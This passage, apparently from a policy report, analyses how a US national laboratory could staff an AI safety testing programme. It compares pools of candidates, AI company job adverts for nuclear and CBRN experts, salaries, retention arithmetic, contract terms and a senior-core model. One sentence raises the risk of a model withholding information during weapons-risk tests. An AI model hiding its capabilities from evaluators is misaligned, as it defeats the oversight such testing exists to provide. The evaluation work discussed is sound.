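Some of the people most willing to quit on principle would object to working at a weapons laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October because its growing military work made her ashamed, and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, resigned the same month over similar concerns, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Neither seems a likely recruit for Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. A programme at Berkeley, whose laboratory does unclassified science, might put off fewer such researchers but would offer less to anyone who wants to work on weapons risks.

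The evidence that a laboratory could recruit these engineers is weak. None of the eight known departures from AI companies led to an ordinary technical job in government, so a laboratory would be unwise to base its staffing plan on these cases.

### Wealthy senior researchers

A researcher with $20 million in savings can ignore most of the salary gap. The authority to build something might attract them, particularly if the law gave the programme access to every leading company's models. At least two researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Burns, have left frontier AI companies for senior government roles.

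But these people can also afford to do almost anything else. They could start a nonprofit, as Irving later did, and choose their own staff and research topics. They would probably turn down a laboratory post under three layers of management. Large holdings in AI companies would also create the same conflicts of interest as at CAISI.

The evidence here is only a handful of cases. But a programme needs only three or four such leaders, and recruiting one could make it easier to recruit everyone else. The laboratory should therefore approach them individually and be willing to change the job to suit them.

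### Academics

A university researcher would probably find a laboratory familiar, because it has large research teams and expensive equipment, and staff can publish some of their work. A machine learning professor who can't afford to run experiments on big models might value the computers most. Someone on UC Berkeley's $156,000 would earn $58,000 more at the top of the nuclear scientist's pay range.

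Tenured professors have more to lose, because they can choose their own research questions for decades, whereas a laboratory programme would have to answer the Department of Energy's questions. Secrecy could also deter young academics, who may have nothing to show a hiring committee after two years of classified tests. A professor could keep the university job and spend a sabbatical year at the laboratory, or work there one day a week, but neither arrangement provides a full-time research lead.

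There is fairly good evidence that scientists accept less money for the freedom to publish, but it comes from biologists and from surveys about company jobs. It is unclear how many academics would choose a US national laboratory over AISI or a well-funded nonprofit such as Resolution.

### Weapons and security scientists

Many scientists at the laboratories already work on problems close to AI misuse. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has advertised for someone to help lead its research on detecting foreign weapons programmes and countering nuclear terrorism. People in that field could move to AI testing without changing employers or giving up the mission they joined for. Many have a security clearance, and they are the only group already earning laboratory salaries.

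The physicists' main weakness is a lack of machine learning experience. A physicist may immediately recognise a dangerous answer from a model but not know how to tell whether the model is withholding information. Pairing each physicist with a machine learning researcher would help, and the physicist would learn on the job.

AI companies want these scientists too. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that in October 2026 Google DeepMind was looking for nuclear experts to test whether its models could help someone develop fission, fusion or thermonuclear weapons. Applicants needed a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience. They also needed to have worked with a US government laboratory and to know about policy on nuclear stockpiles, arms control or related subjects. The job paid $174,000 to $252,000,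 plus a 15% bonus.

Google DeepMind also preferred candidates who had used major laser facilities, and Livermore has one of the largest. The new staff would have to design tests without classified or export-controlled information, by finding harmless scientific problems that require similar knowledge. For example, they might ask a model to simulate a plasma in a published experiment and treat a good answer as a warning about its weapons knowledge. A laboratory could check whether doing well on these substitute problems predicts dangerous ability.

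There were other adverts like this one. Google DeepMind's *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, apparently an earlier listing, offered $197,000 to $291,000 and a bonus. In another copy of that listing, experience at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, was an advantage. According to Jobright, some applicants needed experience at a weapons laboratory or the agency that oversees them. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, CBRN* (2025) covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks and came with equity. OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, almost twice what Anthropic offered for a similar post, according to Antena 3's *Anunțuri de angajare de la OpenAI și Anthropic provoacă îngrijorare*, a Romanian article relaying a March 2026 BBC report.

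| Employer | Job | Date | Salary | Other terms listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently Livermore | Nuclear scientist or engineer | September 2025 | $168,780–$214,032 | None |
| Livermore | Nuclear engineering operations lead | April 2026 | $309,555 | Indefinite post |
| Google DeepMind | Nuclear expert | October 2026 | $174,000–$252,000 | 15% bonus |
| Google DeepMind | Nuclear engineer | Undated | $197,000–$291,000 | Bonus, two-year term |
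| Google DeepMind | Weapons-risk research engineer | October 2025 | $166,000–$244,000 | Bonus, equity |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons specialist | March 2026 | Up to $455,000 | None |

With the bonus but before equity, the October job at Google DeepMind pays about $200,000 to $290,000, which is $31,000 more than the nuclear scientist's range at the bottom and $76,000 more at the top. These are ordinary differences between two employers, and a laboratory could close much of the gap with a raise. The Livermore engineering lead already earns more than the top of Google DeepMind's range, though that job involves much more management. A scientist who likes weapons research and wants a secure job might reasonably stay.

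The adverts are good evidence that companies want laboratory expertise, but they don't show how many scientists have left the laboratories, or whether any of them wanted to work on AI safety before a company approached them. Laboratory scientists are still probably the easiest group for a laboratory programme to recruit, because it can start with people it already employs. Keeping them will be harder, because two years of AI testing will add to experience that companies already want.

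### How many people the programme would need to hire

The number of people a programme must hire each year to stay the same size is its headcount divided by the average stay in years. A programme with 60 staff must hire 30 people a year if they stay for two years on average, or 15 if they stay for four.

If researchers stay two years on average and one candidate in four accepts, the programme would have to make 120 offers a year to get the 30 hires it needs. MATS made that many offers for its summer 2026 programme, and it could consider people of any nationality. The one-in-four rate is only an illustration, because we don't know what share of candidates would accept a laboratory's offer. If half accepted, 60 offers would be enough.

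Clearances make short stays even more of a problem, because a laboratory can't normally put a new recruit into a job that requires a clearance until the clearance comes through. If that takes nine months and recruits do unclassified work in the meantime, someone on a two-year contract has only fifteen months for classified work. The programme would then need 96 staff to have 60 who are cleared.

| Average stay | Hires a year for 60 staff | Offers a year if one in four accepts | Total staff needed for 60 with clearances |
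|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 30 | 120 | 96 |
| Three years | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Four years | 15 | 60 | 74 |
| Six years | 10 | 40 | 69 |

Replacing those 96 people every two years would take 48 hires a year, compared with about 18 for a team of 74 who stay for four years. A programme could avoid some of this extra hiring by limiting classified work to the twenty or so people who need it, or by giving those jobs to scientists who already have clearances.

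The averages also don't show how uneven departures could be in the programme's early years. If it hired 30 people in each of its first two years, all on four-year contracts, nobody would leave until the fifth year, when 30 would leave at once. Mixing three-, four- and five-year contracts would spread the departures out.

### Paying more

Higher pay would help most against employers that don't offer equity. A laboratory salary of $214,000 is below the $250,000 at the bottom of METR's range. A salary of $300,000 would exceed that minimum, and also the top of Google DeepMind's October nuclear range with the bonus included. The raise would make little difference to someone giving up $2.4 million in unvested shares, because the extra $172,000 over two years would cover less than a tenth of the loss.

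Giving all 60 staff that raise would cost about $5.2 million a year. If it extended the average stay from two years to three, the programme would need ten fewer hires a year, at $516,000 per hire avoided. That is hard to justify on retention alone, although the raise might be worthwhile if it also attracted better applicants.

A bonus for finishing a contract would probably be cheaper. If the programme paid $50,000 to everyone who completed four years, and 15 people a year did so, it would spend $750,000 a year. If that raised the average stay from three years to four, the programme would avoid five hires a year at $150,000 each, saving the same amount. The department would have to approve the incentive plan. No laboratory data show that a bonus of this size would keep people, so a trial with one team would be sensible.

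### Fixed terms and leave from companies

Four years looks like a better standard term than two because the programme would hire half as often and staff would have time to wait for a clearance and then finish a project. A parent with a mortgage may still prefer the indefinite posts that laboratories already offer. Fixed terms also exist in industry, where Google DeepMind has advertised a 12-month contract for a chemist and a two-year contract for a nuclear engineer.

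A four-year contract may not have secure funding for all four years. Congress usually funds the department a year at a time, and the Hawley–Blumenthal programme would expire after seven years. The laboratory could promise to move people to other projects if the funding stopped. That would reassure a physicist, but a researcher who came only to work on AI safety might leave anyway.

Leave of absence would attract more company staff than any realistic raise. If the engineer with $2.4 million in unvested shares could spend two years at the laboratory and then return, with vesting paused while they were away, they would lose $312,000 in salary and receive the shares two years late, but they wouldn't forfeit them. If the company let the shares keep vesting, they would lose only the salary.

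A visiting researcher who still owns shares in a company and expects to return to it can't be trusted to test its models impartially. The laboratory could assign visitors to other companies' models, but a harsh report on a competitor would also raise suspicion. It would be safer to have them work on testing methods, test foreign models or train laboratory staff. These limits would exclude them from much of an evaluation programme's work, so the programme could rely on visitors for only a few places.

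Companies would also have to agree. They might do so to influence how the government tests their models, or to have their researchers return with a better understanding of weapons risks. But a company short of good engineers could refuse. No frontier AI company appears to have announced such a scheme with a national laboratory.

### A small senior core

The programme could instead keep a small group of experienced people for a long time and let junior staff leave sooner. Ten senior researchers who stay for six years and 50 juniors who stay for three would need about 18 hires a year, fewer than two of them senior. If the seniors earned $450,000 and the juniors $150,000, salaries would total $12 million a year, an average of $200,000 per person. Paying all 60 people $214,000 would cost slightly more.

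Each senior researcher would supervise five juniors for half a day a week each, leaving half the week for research. Hiring fewer seniors would reduce that time, so their pay is the wrong place to save money. A salary of $450,000 would be very hard to justify to the department as reasonable, but a laboratory could at least cite the similar salaries that METR and Resolution advertise.

Four of the core staff could be weapons or security scientists already at the laboratory, who have clearances and could start immediately on nuclear and biological risks. The other six, all machine learning leads, would have to come from outside and would be the hardest people in the programme to hire. The laboratory should try to sign up two or three of them before it advertises the junior posts, because otherwise it may fill 50 jobs with people who came expecting mentors it doesn't have.
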